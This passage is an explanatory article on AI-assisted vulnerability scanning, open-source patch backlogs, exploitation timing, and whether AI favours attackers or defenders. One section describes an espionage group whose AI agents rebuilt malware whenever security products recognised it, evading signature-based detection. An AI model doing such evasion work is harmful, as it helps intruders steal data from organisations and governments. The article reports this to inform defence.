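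Companies can repair flaws faster when they own the code. Anthropic's customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by May, but Anthropic did not say how many they had repaired.

In November, Anthropic (2026) updated its public dashboard for the open-source scans. The dashboard counts flaws of every severity, so the right comparison is with the broader May figures in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

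| Flaws of every severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Found to be real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled because the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent them nothing new. The backlog may include false alarms that need no patch, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check. The first of Anthropic's reasons is now much weaker, because the 90 days have run out for everything it reported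 before August. In mid-November, the company gave maintainers another 30 days to deal with overdue serious flaws before it publishes them.

Critics have drawn harsher conclusions from the same dashboard. VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, while the figure of 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the debate.

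VulnCheck also points to a jump in the ledger's duplicates, from two to 1,670 since September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump is therefore stronger evidence of repetitive scanning than of VulnCheck's interpretation, that other people are finding the flaws first.

The criticism about the burden on volunteers is stronger. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves. The company has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who wanted every finding. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives figures from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Of the 34 Anthropic reports he had assessed, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor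 ones. One project can't establish an overall error rate, but false alarms take up maintainers' time. If each of 5,000 reports took two hours to check, the work would occupy five people for a year.

### How fast attackers strike and users patch

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, tracks when attackers first use each published flaw. His *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws first attacked in the first half of 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures from the security firm Rapid7 for 43 serious flaws.

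The median time users take to patch, as measured by Verizon, rose by 11 days in a year (Tenable, *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, 2026) to 43 days (Center for Internet Security, *Security Stagflation*). The credit-rating company Moody's separately found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch (Poireault, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, 2026).

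| What was measured | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication (Garrity) | 23%, down from 29% in 2025 | January to June 2026 |
| Median time from publication to first known attack (Garrity) | 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 | January to June 2026 |
| Average time from disclosure to attack, serious flaws only (Pogorelec) | 3 days | July to September 2026 |
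| Time to patch, Verizon (Center for Internet Security) | 43 days, up from 32 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
| Median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to use, Moody's (Poireault) | 87 days | Flaws disclosed in the two years to February 2026 |

The gap between three days and 80 days comes largely from which flaws are counted. VulnCheck's list includes many old flaws and many in add-ons for website software, which attackers may ignore for months. Rapid7's average is a better guide to a serious new flaw in an internet-facing system.

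There is little sign so far that AI has caused a surge in attacks on new flaws. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with the previous two years, even though the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. They had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked. That figure is probably too low, since a victim often can't tell whether an intruder used an agent.

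Verizon's data end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they can't show whether defenders can now repair software faster than agents exploit it. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the researchers attributed the rise in exploitation more to organisations falling behind on patches than to attackers' use of AI.

Installing patches faster would protect against many exploited flaws, but not all. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 61% of the newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a month before the first known attack. If a patch was available when each flaw became public, a hospital that installed every patch within 30 days would have fixed those flaws before the first known attack. Installing every patch within a day would have raised the share to about 77%. For the rest, the hospital would have needed defences that don't depend on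 a patch, such as a divided network.

No hospital can install every patch within a day, but it doesn't have to, because only about 1.4 flaws came under attack for the first time for every 100 that were published. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that attackers concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws, so defenders can decide which to repair first. In Rapid7's sample, 34 of the 43 flaws worked without a login or any action by a user. A hospital should patch such flaws first on any system that outsiders can reach. The US government now tells its own agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

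### Malware that agents rebuild

An intruder with a valid login can still get into a fully patched system. GTG-20006, the Russian-speaking espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, relied heavily on such access. It targeted more than 20 organisations, exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also used stolen credentials to take over the central account server of a North African government agency and copy more than 300,000 national identity records.

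Its agents also rebuilt any malware that security products recognised, which weakens a common defence. Many of these products identify a malicious file by comparing it with descriptions of files that researchers have already seen. This used to slow attackers down, because they had to rewrite a tool each time someone described it. Suppose a product takes one day to recognise a new version. If a programmer then needs 14 days to replace it, the malware is usable for one day in 15, or 7% of the time. If agents need only an hour, it is usable 96% of the time. These figures are invented, and Anthropic says only that capable attackers can now outpace such defences "at least in theory".

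Rebuilding malware changes the file, but the intruder still has to sign in, open mailboxes and copy data out. GTG-20006 mainly got in by tricking people into approving genuine sign-ins to their email accounts. Requiring a second proof of identity may not stop this, because the victim approves the login. An organisation can still restrict which devices may join an account, end suspicious sessions and limit how much mail one account can export, and these measures work equally well however often the malware is rebuilt.

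### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Optimists point out that any version of a program contains a finite number of flaws, and that its maker can search for them before anyone else has a copy. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners already check new software with Mythos Preview before release. It also suggests using models to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent a common type of error where a program reads or changes the wrong part of a computer's memory. Anthropic has a financial interest in this work because it sells the models, but Garrity, who thinks the company has exaggerated the danger, also expects better models to help defenders more than attackers.

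Maintainers can clear a program's flaws only if they repair them faster than developers add new ones. Suppose a program has 500 serious flaws and its maintainers repair 200 a year. If new code adds 50 a year, they will finish in a little over three years. If developers use AI to write much more code, and this adds 250 flaws a year, the total will grow by 50 a year.

Much of the benefit of repairing flaws may also come late, when few remain, because an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each remaining flaw. With 100 flaws left, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one, and repairing half of them barely changes that. With five left, the chance of finding at least one is still 67%, and with one left it is 20%.

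This calculation is too pessimistic if attackers and defenders use similar models, since defenders would then tend to repair the same flaws that attackers would have found. This overlap makes each repair more valuable, but it also makes it dangerous to leave a reported flaw unpatched, so whether it helps maintainers depends on how quickly they patch.

Pessimists doubt that repairs will reach the systems that need them. A router whose manufacturer no longer supports it may never get a patch, and attackers still often target devices at the edge of a network. Volunteer maintainers can't be ordered to work faster, and the Center for Internet Security says that a backlog of vulnerability reports has forced some programmes that accept them, including curl's, to close. Users also have more patches to install than ever, and Microsoft broke its own record for the number of patches in three consecutive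 monthly releases. Each patch reveals a flaw to attackers while some organisations have yet to install it, so a wave of discoveries can leave a hospital that patches slowly less safe for months, even though the software itself improves.

Whether defenders can keep up probably depends on how quickly they can repair software and install the repairs. AI already seems to favour the defenders of a product such as a web browser, whose maker can repair it quickly and update most users' copies automatically. It probably favours attackers against a small water utility with old equipment and nobody to install patches.

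Future data could show which group is growing. The optimists' case would strengthen if the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws shrank while scanning continued, and if organisations began to patch exposed systems within days. It would weaken if the number of flaws attacked within a month started to rise along with the number published, or if patches kept taking longer to install.

The most revealing test would be to scan each new release of a well-maintained program with the best model available. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. If the next few generations of models find fewer and fewer flaws, Mozilla may have found nearly all the serious ones. If each generation finds hundreds more, defenders will have to keep trying to fix each new batch before attackers exploit it.
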